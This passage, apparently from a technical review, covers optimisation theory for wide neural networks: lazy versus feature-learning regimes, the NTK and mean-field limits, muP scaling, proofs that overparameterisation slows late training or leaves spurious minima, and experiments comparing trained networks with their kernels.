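Even a model with a single weight can be in the kernel regime, where the kernel barely changes during training, if its output is multiplied by a large constant α. Suppose the model is f(w) = α(w² − 1) and it is trained from w = 1, where the output is 0, towards an output of 1. Training ends at w = √(1 + 1/α). With α = 1, the weight moves from 1 to 1.41 and the kernel, (df/dw)² = 4α²w², doubles. With α = 100, the weight moves only to 1.005 and the kernel grows by 1%.

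Chizat and colleagues derived a general test by comparing two effects of one small training step: the relative fall in the loss and the relative change in the model's derivative. Training is lazy if the loss changes much more than the derivative does. For the squared loss, this happens when

$$\kappa = \| f(w_0) - y \| \, \frac{\| D^2 f(w_0) \|}{\| D f(w_0) \|^2} \ll 1,$$

where Df and D²f are the first and second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. In the example, κ = 1/(2α). Multiplying any model's output by α multiplies both derivatives by α, so κ shrinks like 1/α as long as the starting error stays bounded. In a ReLU network, larger starting weights do the same job.

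The scale of the initial weights can determine whether a network of a given width trains well. In one experiment, a network with 50 hidden units was trained with SGD to imitate one with 3, using a continuous supply of new 100-dimensional inputs. With small initial weights, it reached a low loss. With large ones, training was lazy and the loss settled at a higher value. With intermediate ones, the loss was still falling slowly when the experiment ended.

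Lazy training also did badly on images. Chizat and colleagues widened two standard convolutional networks, VGG-11 eightfold and a ResNet sevenfold, and trained them on CIFAR-10 with and without multiplying the output by ten million, which makes training lazy. The ordinary versions reached 99.9% and 99.4% accuracy on the training images, and the lazy versions only 61.0% and 55.0%. A linearised network of this size has more than enough weights to fit every training image, and Chizat and colleagues attributed the low training accuracy to poor conditioning (very unequal kernel eigenvalues). These wide networks in the kernel regime were much harder to train than ordinary networks of the same width.

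### Two output scales for the same network

Now take the two-layer network of width p again, with a general output scale α:

$$f(x) = \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{p} a_j\, \sigma(w_j \cdot x).$$

A training step with learning rate η moves each neuron by about ηα. The output changes by about ηα²p, since each of the p neurons contributes α times its movement. For the output to change at the same speed at every width, η has to be about 1/(α²p), and each neuron then moves by about 1/(αp).

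With α = 1/√p, the learning rate stays constant and each neuron moves by about 1/√p, as in the NTK proofs. With α = 1/p, the learning rate has to grow in proportion to p, and each neuron moves by about 1 at any width. This agrees with Chizat and colleagues' bound on κ for two-layer networks, which is 1/√p + 1/(αp) up to constants. Training becomes lazier as width increases if αp goes to infinity, which no longer happens once α shrinks as fast as 1/p.

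The difference is easy to compute exactly in a stripped-down case. Suppose there is one training input, x = 1, with label 1, the units pass on their input unchanged, and the output weights a_j stay fixed at +1 or −1. Gradient descent moves every w_j by the same distance c, in the direction of a_j, which raises the output by αpc. Training therefore ends when

$$c = \frac{1 - f(0)}{\alpha p},$$

where f(0) stands for the output at time zero. At a width of 10,000 and a scale of 1/√p, f(0) is a random number of about size 1 and each weight moves by about 0.01. At a scale of 1/p, the network starts with an output within a few hundredths of zero, and each weight moves by about 1.

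In a ReLU network, how far training moves each unit's value before the ReLU determines whether the features change, because a unit can switch on or off for an input only if it starts close enough to zero. With standard normal starting values, 0.8% of units start within 0.01 of zero, and 68% start within 1. At the 1/√p scale, almost every unit still responds to the same inputs as at initialisation. At the 1/p scale, a large share of the hidden units can come to respond to different inputs, which changes the kernel.

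St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, argue that a sharp division between lazy training and feature learning is too simple. In their experiments with wide ReLU networks under the NTK scaling, the changes in individual activations vanished with width, but the combined length of all the changes did not. They also proved that the last hidden layer's activations do not stay constant. These results agree with the arithmetic above, since p changes of size 1/√p have a combined length of about 1. But the full vector of activations has a length of about √p, so the layer changes by about 1% at a width of 10,000. Whether to call this feature learning is mostly a matter of definition, and a change this small doesn't undermine the claim that the kernel stays nearly fixed.

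### Training as a moving distribution of neurons

At the 1/p scale, the network's output is an average over its neurons. An average depends only on how many neurons have each setting of the weights, and not on which neuron is which. Write θ = (a, w) for one neuron's weights and φ(x; θ) = aσ(w · x) for its output. If ρ is the distribution of the neurons over all possible settings, then

$$f(x) = \int \phi(x; \theta)\, d\rho(\theta).$$

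A finite network is a distribution with mass 1/p on each of p points. As p grows, the points can fill out a smooth density, and training becomes the movement of this density. This is the mean-field limit. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, derived its equation for SGD on the squared loss. Up to a rescaling of time, it is

$$\frac{\partial \rho_t}{\partial t} = \nabla_\theta \cdot \big( \rho_t\, \nabla_\theta \Psi(\theta; \rho_t) \big), \qquad \Psi(\theta; \rho) = \mathbb{E}\big[ (f(x) - y)\, \phi(x; \theta) \big].$$

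The function Ψ measures how much a neuron with weights θ would add to the network's current errors. Training moves each neuron's weights down the gradient of Ψ, which changes f and therefore Ψ.

Although the loss is a convex function of ρ, gradient descent can get stuck at a density that doesn't minimize it. It can only move mass continuously, so the density stops changing if every neuron sits at a flat point of Ψ, even when a better arrangement exists.

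Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, found two conditions under which gradient flow on a distribution of neurons can converge only to a global minimum of the loss. The first is that multiplying some or all of a neuron's weights by a positive factor multiplies its output by a power of that factor. For instance, doubling the input and output weights of a ReLU unit multiplies its output by four. The second is that the starting distribution covers, roughly speaking, every direction.

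The proof starts from a distribution that is not a global minimum. There is then some θ with Ψ(θ) < 0, so adding neurons there would lower the loss. A neuron pointing in the direction of θ can also lower the loss by growing, because scaling it up makes Ψ more negative. The covering condition continues to hold during training because continuous movement of the density cannot leave a gap in the directions covered. Some neurons therefore always point in the direction of θ, and they grow until the density moves away from the starting distribution.

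The guarantee is weaker than the NTK one in several ways. It assumes that the flow converges, and it gives neither a rate nor a sufficient width. Only an infinite set of neurons can meet the covering condition exactly. Ordinary ReLU units have discontinuous gradients, so the ReLU version of the theorem replaces each weight by its signed square. It also needs a regularity condition that is hard to check. But modest widths were enough in Chizat and Bach's simulations. When the target was made of 4 ReLU neurons and two weights set each trained neuron's direction, networks with 10 and 100 neurons reached a global minimum, while one with 5 did not.

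Mei and colleagues studied a version of SGD that never reuses an example, adds random noise to each step and pulls the weights towards zero. They proved that, if the noise is small but not zero, this procedure comes close to the best achievable regularised loss from almost any smooth starting distribution of the weights. The number of steps does not depend on the width, but it can grow exponentially with the number of weights per neuron. The width that the theorem requires also grows exponentially with the training time.

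Mei and colleagues had no general theorem for SGD without noise, and they gave an example in which it can fail. They trained a network of 800 neurons, with an activation function that first fell and then rose, to separate two clouds of points with the same centre and different spreads. The network ended with either a low or a high error depending on the size of its starting weights, and the mean-field equation predicted both outcomes. Its neurons had no output weights, so they lacked the scaling property that Chizat and Bach's theorem requires. For a steadily increasing activation function, Mei and colleagues proved that SGD nearly reaches the optimum in high dimensions, with a number of examples proportional to the dimension and independent of the width.

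The mean-field equation does not contain the width p, so once a network is wide enough to follow the equation, adding neurons changes neither the path of the loss nor the training time. Neither the mean-field theory nor the NTK theory predicts that doubling the width of an already very wide network speeds up training, even though neurons behave very differently in the two theories.

### Deriving the maximal update parameterisation

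The mean-field scaling for two layers is a special case of the maximal update parameterisation, μP, which Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, introduced for networks of any depth. For one hidden layer, the rule follows from a short calculation. Absorb the output scale into the output weights, so that

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{p} v_j\, \sigma(w_j \cdot x),$$

and allow the two layers to have different learning rates, η_w and η_v. The input dimension is fixed and the hidden weights start at about size 1. One step on an example with residual r gives

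$$\Delta w_j = -\eta_w\, r\, v_j\, \sigma'(w_j \cdot x)\, x, \qquad \Delta v_j = -\eta_v\, r\, \sigma(w_j \cdot x).$$

Write v for the typical size of an output weight. The sizes of the resulting changes are

- η_w v for each neuron's hidden weights,
- p η_w v² for the output, through the hidden weights,
- p η_v for the output, through the output weights.

The contributions to the output add up instead of cancelling, because every neuron moves in the direction that reduces the error.

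All three changes should have size 1 at every width. Dividing the second by the first gives pv = 1, so the output weights must have size 1/p. Then η_w = p and η_v = 1/p. In practice, one tunes a base learning rate η and multiplies it by these factors. Substituting v_j = a_j/p recovers the mean-field network with output scale 1/p and a learning rate proportional to p in both layers.

The calculation also shows that if the output weights have size 1/√p, as in the NTK scaling, the hidden learning rate can't exceed about 1 without the output exploding, and each neuron moves by only 1/√p. Starting with output weights smaller than 1/p makes little difference, because the first few steps bring them up to that size. μP moves the hidden features as much as possible while keeping the output stable, which is why it is called the maximal update parametrization.

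The standard parameterisation also starts with output weights of size 1/√p, but it uses the same learning rate η for both layers. Updates to the output weights change the output by about pη per step, so η must shrink in proportion to 1/p. A learning rate that suits 100 units is about 100 times too high for 10,000. At the reduced rate, hidden weights move by about 1/p^{3/2} per step, or a millionth at a width of 10,000, and nearly all the learning happens in the output layer. In deeper networks the middle layers also contribute to learning, but the change in their features still shrinks toward zero as the width grows.

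Yang and Hu studied a large family of such scaling rules. They proved that every rule in it under which training is stable and changes the output leads to either feature learning or a fixed kernel in the infinite-width limit, but never both. The standard and NTK parameterisations lead to a fixed kernel.

With more layers, the matrices between hidden layers need a rule of their own. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, give one condition that covers every layer. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For features to keep changing at every width, both the weight matrix and its updates should have a spectral norm of about

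$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{number of outputs of the layer}}{\text{number of inputs of the layer}}}.$$

The required spectral norm is 1/√p for the output layer, which p weights of size 1/p satisfy, and 1 for a p × p matrix between hidden layers. A random p × p matrix has this norm when its entries are of size 1/√p, but a training update has it with entries of size 1/p because they are all coordinated.

This explains why extending the mean-field scaling directly to deep networks fails. If the random starting entries of a p × p matrix have size 1/p, its norm is about 1/√p, so the signal shrinks at every layer. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, report that in mean-field networks with more than four layers, the features and gradients vanish in the infinite-width limit, so training starts at a stationary point.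 By 2021, global convergence theorems for the mean-field limit covered networks with up to three layers. Tsipory and colleagues write that guarantees for mean-field networks of finite width remain limited, and that they could not extend their own proof with noise to the mean-field scaling.

Chen and colleagues proved that if training converges for a deep network under μP in the infinite-width limit, it converges to a global minimum. The theorem covers smooth activation functions such as tanh. It assumes that no inner product between training inputs is zero and that no two have the same absolute value, which holds for random continuous data. Under these conditions, the features of different training examples change substantially but remain linearly independent throughout training. An update to the output weights is a sum of these features, each multiplied by its example's error, so it can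 be zero only if every error is zero. Like Chizat and Bach's result, the theorem does not show that training converges, or how fast.

They also trained networks with three hidden layers and widths from 8 to 4,096 on ten CIFAR-10 images. As the width grew, the relative change of the features held steady under μP and shrank under the standard parameterisation. Under the deep mean-field scaling, the features changed, but those of different images became nearly dependent. All the networks fitted the ten images, so the experiment doesn't provide evidence about ease of training.

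### The parameterisations compared

The table applies to very wide networks. The "base learning rate" is the number one sets by hand, before applying any width factor the parameterisation prescribes.

| Parameterisation | What moves | Guarantee about training | A fixed base learning rate as width grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | the output; hidden features less and less | zero loss above a large finite width, if the rate shrinks like 1/p | eventually makes training unstable |
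| NTK | the output; each neuron by about 1/√p | zero loss at an exponential rate above a large finite width | stays stable, but features freeze |
| Mean-field, one hidden layer (same as μP) | the output and each neuron, by about 1 | a global minimum if training converges, in the infinite-width limit; usually no rate | stays stable, and features move equally at every width |
| Mean-field in every layer of a deep network | features in shallow networks; nothing at the start beyond four layers | global convergence for up to three layers | stalls in deep networks |
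| μP, deep | the output and the features of every layer | a global minimum if training comes to rest, at infinite width; no rate | stays stable, and features move equally at every width |

These theories usually give no convergence rate, except in special cases of two-layer networks. Tsipory and colleagues discuss one in which noisy training with a large output scale converges exponentially down to a floor set by the noise. The proof works because the distribution of neurons stays close to where it started, so it resembles the NTK proofs more than Chizat and Bach's.

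The table shows that the strongest guarantees apply to the scalings under which features freeze, while the scalings that let features change have weaker guarantees. But Chizat and colleagues' image classifiers trained poorly when features were frozen. μP also makes it easier to compare widths, because the learning rate doesn't need to be lowered as the network gets wider. Experiments on language models test how well this works.

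### Growing width and depth together

All of these limits hold depth fixed while width goes to infinity, but the result can depend on how fast depth grows relative to width. St-Arnaud and colleagues cite earlier proofs that when depth is large relative to width, the NTK at the start of training varies so much between random initializations that its infinite-width limit approximates it poorly. They study networks whose depth also goes to infinity, but far more slowly than their width.

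In that case, the infinite-width kernel of a ReLU network takes nearly the same value for every pair of different inputs. The kernel matrix on the training inputs is still invertible, so the network can fit its training labels, but the fully trained network gives nearly the same output for every new input. St-Arnaud and colleagues avoid this by choosing both the depth and the stopping time based on the size of the dataset, and prove that the output then remains well-behaved as the dataset grows. The result covers gradient flow on the squared loss with inputs on a sphere, and the features remain those of the kernel regime.

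Residual networks offer another way to take depth to infinity, and the limit depends on a choice of scale, much as it does for width. If each of L layers adds a random correction of size 1/√L, the corrections add up to size 1 and the signal follows a random path through the layers. If each correction has size 1/L, the randomness averages out and the signal follows a smooth path described by an ordinary differential equation.

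Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues (2026), in *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers*, use the 1/L scale for transformers, the architecture of most language models. A transformer represents a text as a set of vectors called tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head updates a token with a weighted average of the others. In the joint limit of infinitely many layers and heads, the layer number becomes a continuous depth s between 0 and 1, and token x_i changes with depth according to

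$$\frac{dx_i}{ds} = \int \frac{\sum_j e^{\langle Q x_i + q,\, x_j \rangle}\, V x_j}{\sum_j e^{\langle Q x_i + q,\, x_j \rangle}}\; d\rho(Q, q, V \mid s).$$

The matrix Q and vector q determine which tokens a head attends to, and V determines what it adds. As in the two-layer case, ρ is a distribution over the weights of single units. Here the units are attention heads, and each depth has its own distribution. Training changes these distributions without mixing heads from different depths.

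Barboni and colleagues prove that gradient flow on this model converges exponentially to a global minimum under two main assumptions: the part of the NTK that comes from V is positive at the start of training, and the initial loss is small enough. They show that the first assumption is mild, since it holds, for instance, with probability 1 when the training sequences consist of tokens drawn independently from a continuous distribution. To show this, they modified the attention layer slightly. They held the key weight matrix fixed, which does not reduce what the layer can express, and added the bias q, which breaks a symmetry that could otherwise make the kernel degenerate.

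The assumption about the initial loss is much more restrictive. Training has to begin near a solution, so the theorem doesn't explain why a transformer with random starting weights and a high loss should reach one. Barboni and colleagues note that earlier proofs for a single attention layer used an NTK-type rescaling, which is equivalent to assuming a small initial loss. Their model lets the attention heads move as in the mean-field limit, but its convergence guarantee still relies on a kernel that is positive at the start and stays positive along a short path.

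## Theorems in which extra width slows training or leaves bad minima

Extra neurons can also slow training, and the clearest proofs of this come from teacher–student problems, in which a student network learns to reproduce the labels produced by a fixed teacher network. "Overparameterised" here means wider than the teacher. Most of the proofs use the population loss, which averages the error over all possible inputs instead of a finite training set. The inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, and training usually changes only the hidden weights.

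### Several neurons learning one

Xu and Du (2023), in *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron*, studied a teacher with a single ReLU neuron v and a student that adds up p of them:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{p} \sigma(w_i \cdot x), \qquad L = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - \sigma(v \cdot x))^2\big].$$

Earlier work had shown that a student with one neuron converges exponentially fast. Xu and Du proved that with two or more neurons and small random starting weights, the loss falls only at a rate of 1/t³, where t is training time. They proved both an upper and a lower bound, and the lower bound shows that the loss can't fall faster than this.

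One of their examples, with two student neurons that are mirror images of each other, shows where the slowness comes from. Let v = (1, 0), w₁ = (½, ε) and w₂ = (½, −ε). The two neurons add up to v, so whenever both are active, or both inactive, the student's output is exactly right. It is wrong only for inputs that activate one neuron and not the other, which form a wedge where |x₁| < 2ε|x₂|. The wedge contains a share of inputs proportional to ε, and the error there is also of size ε, so the mean squared error is of order ε³. Working out the constants for small ε gives

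$$L \approx \frac{4\varepsilon^3}{3\pi}, \qquad \frac{d\varepsilon}{dt} \approx -\frac{2\varepsilon^2}{\pi}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \varepsilon \approx \frac{\pi}{2t} \quad \text{and} \quad L \approx \frac{\pi^2}{6t^3}.$$

As the neurons close in on the target, fewer and fewer inputs produce any error that could push them further.

A single neuron that starts near zero and points in the right direction has a loss of about e⁻ᵗ/4, so it reaches a loss of 10⁻⁶ at t ≈ 12 and 10⁻¹² at t ≈ 26. The pair reaches the same losses at t ≈ 118 and t ≈ 11,800. Reducing the loss by another factor of a million therefore adds 14 units of time for the single neuron but multiplies the pair's training time by 100.

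Some starting points avoid the slowdown. If all the student neurons point exactly along v, or if they are all identical, the loss falls exponentially. A random start has zero probability of producing either arrangement, and training doesn't create one later. Xu and Du found that when the parts of the neurons perpendicular to v all point in similar directions, training turns these parts away from each other, and the total distance between them shrinks no faster than 1/t.

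The slowdown affects only the end of training. The neurons first turn towards v and then grow until their sum nearly matches it. As they grow, the error along v shrinks exponentially, at a rate proportional to p. A wider student therefore finishes this stage sooner at a fixed learning rate, but the highest stable learning rate is inversely proportional to p.

The theorem doesn't show that ten neurons are slower than two, since the exponent is the same for every p ≥ 2 and the bounds on the constants are loose. It also assumes starting weights smaller than about p⁻⁴²²⁶ times the length of v. For two neurons, that factor is about 10⁻¹²⁷², too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. But this condition seems to be a limitation of the proof, because Xu and Du saw the same slowdown in simulations with a starting scale of 0.1.

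### Slower finishes and faster starts with quadratic units

Martin, Bach and Biroli (2023), in *On the Impact of Overparameterization on the Training*, found a similar effect in networks whose units square their input instead of applying a ReLU. The output of such a network depends on its hidden weights only through a d × d matrix, the average of wwᵀ over the neurons, where d is the number of input dimensions. The student has to match the teacher's matrix. If it has at least as many neurons as the teacher, gradient flow reaches zero population loss from almost every start, so there are no bad minima to get stuck in. The speed depends on how the two widths compare with d:

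| Teacher neurons | Student neurons | Bound on the loss, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| d or more | d or more | e^(−8μt) |
| fewer than d | same as the teacher | e^(−4μt) |
| fewer than d | more than the teacher | 1/t² |

Here μ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the teacher's matrix. When the teacher has fewer neurons than there are input dimensions, a student of the teacher's size (exact parameterisation) converges fastest. Simulations agreed with the last two rates. Martin and colleagues note that this does not help in choosing a width, because the teacher's size is unknown in advance.

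The 1/t² rate comes from surplus neurons that have to shrink to zero. A surplus neuron of length u adds an error of about u² to the output, so it adds about u⁴ to the loss, and the gradient that shrinks it is only of order u³. Therefore u² falls like 1/t and the loss like 1/t².

Xiong, Ding and Du (2023), in *How Over-Parameterization Slows Down Gradient Descent in Matrix Sensing*, proved a matching lower bound for a closely related problem, in which gradient descent recovers a low-rank matrix by writing it as XXᵀ with too many columns in X. They also found that writing the matrix as a product FGᵀ of two separate factors restores exponential convergence. In a one-dimensional example, a surplus product fg should be zero and the loss is ½(fg)². Gradient flow keeps f² − g² constant. If that constant is c > 0, then f² never drops below c, and g shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ct). The slowdown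 therefore depends on how the model is written, not only on redundant weights. But the random starting weights determine c, so smaller ones make the exponential rate slower. Xiong and colleagues removed this dependence by rescaling the two factors once, near the end of training.

An earlier result seems to show the opposite. Wang and Abernethy (2020), in *Understanding How Over-Parametrization Leads to Acceleration*, also used quadratic units, with a single teacher neuron, 10 input dimensions and 200 training examples. They trained students with 1, 3 and 10 neurons, and the larger students needed fewer steps to reach the region where the loss falls quickly. A larger effective learning rate doesn't fully explain this, because 0.2 was the best of the ten learning rates they tried for every student, and the larger students were still faster at that rate.

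Their explanation concerns the start of training, when the neurons are small and barely affect one another. For a teacher of length 1 and a learning rate η, each neuron's component along the teacher grows by a factor of about 1 + 3η per step. Together, p neurons start with a component about √p times as large as one neuron's, which saves about ln √p / ln(1 + 3η) steps. For ten neurons this is about 380 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, but only two or three at 0.2. By the same arithmetic, a single neuron with starting weights √p times as large would save as many steps, so part of the benefit comes from starting farther from zero.

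Wang and Abernethy's theorem assumes that the neurons hardly interact early on, which they observed in simulations but did not prove. They also state a lemma that the final convergence is exponential for any number of student neurons, but this can't be right for more than one. Suppose one neuron already equals the teacher and a second, of length u, is perpendicular to it. By their gradient formula, the second shrinks at the rate 3u³, which leads to the slow finish that Martin and colleagues describe. The theorem therefore supports only a faster start, which is compatible with a slower finish. Which effect matters more depends on how low the loss has to go.

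*The critical slowing down in training diffusion models* (2026) reports much faster convergence when a second linear layer is added to a one-layer model that could already represent the same functions. Because the speedup comes from added depth, it provides little evidence about the effect of width.

### Bad minima that extra neurons remove, and some that remain

The slow students above still reach zero loss, but a run stuck in a bad local minimum, which the literature calls spurious, does not. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) gives a computer-assisted proof that such minima exist when a ReLU student has exactly as many neurons as its teacher, for teachers with 6 to 20 neurons whose weight vectors are orthogonal. In the paper's experiments, gradient descent often ended in one of these minima, and more often in larger networks.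 Adding one neuron to the student made this much rarer. With two extra neurons, it never happened in networks of up to 20 neurons, according to *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (Safran, Yehudai and Shamir, 2020).

Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, worked out what these minima look like. In the simplest, one student neuron points away from the teacher neuron it should match, and the others adjust to offset its error until the gradient is zero. Other minima have two or more reversed neurons, each number with its own level of loss. Huang and colleagues simulated gradient flow from 10,000 random starts with a teacher of 17 neurons:

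| Where the run ended | 17 student neurons | 18 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero loss | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| One reversed neuron | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| Two reversed neurons | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| Three reversed neurons | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| Four reversed neurons | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

One extra neuron eliminates the minima with a single reversed neuron, but minima with several reversed neurons remain, and some training runs still end in them. These are not just the old minima with an idle neuron added, so a study that only adds a neuron to a known bad minimum would miss them. The benefit of a second extra neuron is less certain than the table suggests. In the paper's comparison of optimisers, plain gradient descent with 19 neurons reached zero loss in 77.50% of runs, compared with 99.48% when the output weights were also trained. Both rates are far above the 13% for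 a student of the teacher's size.

Safran and colleagues proved that adding a neuron can turn a bad minimum into a saddle point. When a student network is stuck at a bad minimum, as in the three-unit XOR networks, splitting one of its neurons leaves its function unchanged but creates a direction in which the loss decreases. The proof requires a condition on the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors, which the researchers checked numerically.

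The extra neuron also changes the shape of the loss around the global minima. When student and teacher have the same width, the loss around each global minimum curves upwards in every direction, with a curvature of at least ¼ − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.09, so gradient descent that gets close enough converges exponentially. Safran and colleagues showed that with any surplus neuron, the loss is not even convex near its global minima. It also fails the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the squared gradient to be at least a fixed multiple of the loss. Without that condition, the loss can end up falling only as 1/t³, so the extra neuron can slow the end of training even though it makes runs more reliable.

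Very wide ReLU networks can have bad minima too. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape* (2023) reviews examples for finite datasets and for the population loss. A simple bad minimum exists at any width when negative biases switch off every hidden unit on every training input. Small changes to the weights then leave the outputs at zero, so training cannot begin. But gradient descent is very unlikely to start there. With random weights and no initial biases, each unit is off for a given input with probability ½, so 100 units are all off with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

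### Why the NTK proof still holds

The NTK proof relies on a positive λ_min, which gives dL/dt ≤ −2λ_min L. In the example with two mirrored neurons,

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx -\frac{6\varepsilon}{\pi}\, L,$$

so the rate itself falls to zero as ε does. The population loss covers infinitely many inputs, and a kernel over infinitely many inputs has eigenvalues that are zero or arbitrarily close to it. There is no positive λ_min to stop the rate from falling.

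With a finite training set, however, the training loss can reach zero while the population loss still has a long way to fall. The two neurons are wrong only inside the wedge, and a thin enough wedge usually contains no training inputs. With 1,000 random inputs and ε = 0.0001, the wedge is empty with a probability of about 88%. When it is empty, the student fits the training set exactly but still makes errors on some other inputs.

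The two theorems also differ in their starting weights and targets:

| | NTK proof for two-layer ReLU networks | Slow convergence with one teacher neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | n training examples | all Gaussian inputs |
| Smallest kernel eigenvalue | stays above a positive value | no positive lower bound |
| Starting weights | size 1; each neuron hardly moves | near zero; each neuron turns towards the teacher |
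| Target | any labels, even random ones | one ReLU neuron |
| Width | at least of order n⁶ | any width from two neurons up |

*A Local Polyak-Lojasiewicz and Descent Lemma of Gradient Descent* (2025) lists large width and large starting weights as restrictive assumptions of NTK convergence proofs. Adding training examples also cannot extend the NTK guarantee to the population loss, because as the inputs crowd together, λ₀ shrinks towards zero and the required width grows without limit. Safran and colleagues cite a proof that the NTK cannot explain how a network learns even a single ReLU neuron unless the width is exponential in the input dimension.

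Ordinary training passes repeatedly over a fixed dataset, so its loss function is closer to the one in the NTK setting. Its network width and how far its neurons move are closer to the teacher–student setting. The population loss is a better model when training uses a steady supply of new examples, as much language-model training does. Even then, the 1/t³ convergence late in training may rarely matter, because real data seldom come from a small network that the student can match exactly, and the loss levels off at a higher value.

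Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, combined features of both settings. Their teacher is a linear function, which two ReLU neurons can represent. The student has two or more hidden neurons, and SGD trains both of its layers one example at a time, reusing a fixed dataset. If the starting weights are small enough, the student reaches any chosen population error ε in a number of steps that grows roughly as d²/ε³. This bound depends only logarithmically on width, so the theorem shows neither a large penalty nor an advantage for wide students. In one simulation with 1,000 hidden neurons and 2,000 examples, the population loss fell below 10⁻⁶ after 6,440 steps.

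The guarantee covers training only until it reaches the chosen error, so it doesn't cover how fast the loss falls afterwards. Tsikouras and colleagues show that near a perfect fit, the population loss can rise as slowly as the cube of the distance from that fit, as in the example with two mirrored neurons. They leave open whether SGD slows down there.

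## Controlled experiments that vary width

The guarantee that very wide networks reach zero training loss relies on their staying in the kernel regime. If practical networks leave that regime, the guarantee does not explain why they train well.

### Whether practical networks train in the kernel regime

In 2019, Arora, Du and colleagues, in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, gave the first efficient method for computing the exact NTK of an infinitely wide convolutional network. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, and its width is the number of filters, or channels, in each layer. With the exact kernel, one can find the predictions of an infinitely wide network without training anything. Let K be the kernel on the training inputs, and let k(x) list the kernel's values between a new input x and each training input. If the output starts at zero,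 the fully trained network predicts

$$f(x) = k(x)^{\top} K^{-1} y.$$

Arora and colleagues did this calculation for CIFAR-10 and also trained ordinary networks with the same layers. They trained the networks without data augmentation and other common aids, which the kernel calculation also lacks. Some architectures used pooling, which here means averaging each channel over the whole image before the last layer. The table gives accuracy on test images.

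| Layers | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.97% | 64.47% | 63.81% | 70.47% |
| 4 | 60.20% | 65.52% | 80.93% | 75.93% |
| 6 | 64.11% | 66.03% | 83.75% | 76.73% |
| 11 | 69.48% | 65.90% | 82.92% | 77.43% |
| 21 | 75.57% | 64.09% | 83.30% | 77.08% |

Kernels were more accurate for shallow architectures, and trained networks were more accurate for deep ones. The best kernel was 5.5 percentage points less accurate than the network with the same layers. Arora and colleagues inferred that finite width has benefits and that theories of the kernel regime cannot fully explain the success of neural networks. The gap shows that the finite and infinite networks learn different functions, but accuracy on new images is weak evidence of how easy they are to train.

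A year later, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, looked for the causes of such gaps. A fully connected network with three layers of 2,048 units scored 47.8% on CIFAR-10, while its kernel scored 58.1%. Averaging the outputs of 64 networks trained from different random starts raised the score to 58.1%, so the single network's deficit came mostly from randomness. A convolutional network with pooling beat its kernel by 80.3% to 77.0%, and averaging raised its score to 84.1%, so randomness cannot explain that gap. Learning rates above the limit for near-linear training and a penalty on large weights also made networks differ from their kernels.

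In one of their experiments, they replaced the pooled convolutional network with its linear approximation around the starting weights, which keeps it in the kernel regime. After more than ten million steps, its training accuracy was still below 90%, while the ordinary network fitted the training images. Pooling makes the kernel's eigenvalues about 1,024 times more unequal, so some errors shrink extremely slowly. As in the experiments of Chizat and colleagues, leaving the kernel regime made training easier.

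Test accuracy usually rose with width in the 2020 comparison. The exception was the convolutional network without pooling under the NTK parameterisation, which did best at an intermediate width. *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that kernels improve less than networks do with extra training data, even when the kernel comes from a partly trained network.

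Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, tested the conditions for near-linear training directly. They took two conditions that together guarantee fast convergence for natural gradient descent, a method that adjusts each step for how strongly the weights affect the outputs. The first is that the starting kernel has a positive smallest eigenvalue, which was easy to satisfy. The second concerns J, the matrix of the gradients of all the training outputs, which gives the kernel as K = JJᵀ. It must barely change anywhere near the starting weights θ₀:

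$$\| J(\theta) - J(\theta_0) \| \le \frac{C}{3} \sqrt{\lambda_{\min}} \quad \text{whenever} \quad \| \theta - \theta_0 \| \le \frac{3\, \| r(0) \|}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}}, \qquad \text{with } C \le \tfrac12.$$

None of the tested networks met this condition. A two-layer ReLU network with 16 training points failed to meet it even with ten million hidden units. The theoretical bound on the change in J shrinks only with the inverse sixth root of the width, so halving it takes 64 times as many units. For a wide residual network and 400 CIFAR-10 images, C was many orders of magnitude too large, and using more images increased it further.

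This test is stricter than ordinary training requires, because the condition covers every direction around the starting point and a run follows only one path. In a second experiment, Wenger and colleagues trained networks on a sequence of image tasks and measured how far the weights moved relative to their starting size. In a two-layer network, the relative movement approached zero as width grew. In wide residual networks trained to high accuracy, it stayed large even at widths beyond those in common use.

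Other networks stay closer to the kernel regime, at least for part of training. In the small-step MNIST runs of Aich and colleagues, the kernel's smallest eigenvalue changed by at most 22% at widths of 128 to 512. *How Learnable Grids Recover Fine Detail in Low Dimensions* (2025) reports that the kernel of a width-512 network changed greatly early in training, then stayed nearly constant for the second half. A fixed kernel might describe the end of such a run well, but it would be one the network had learned, whereas the convergence theorems use the kernel at the start of training.

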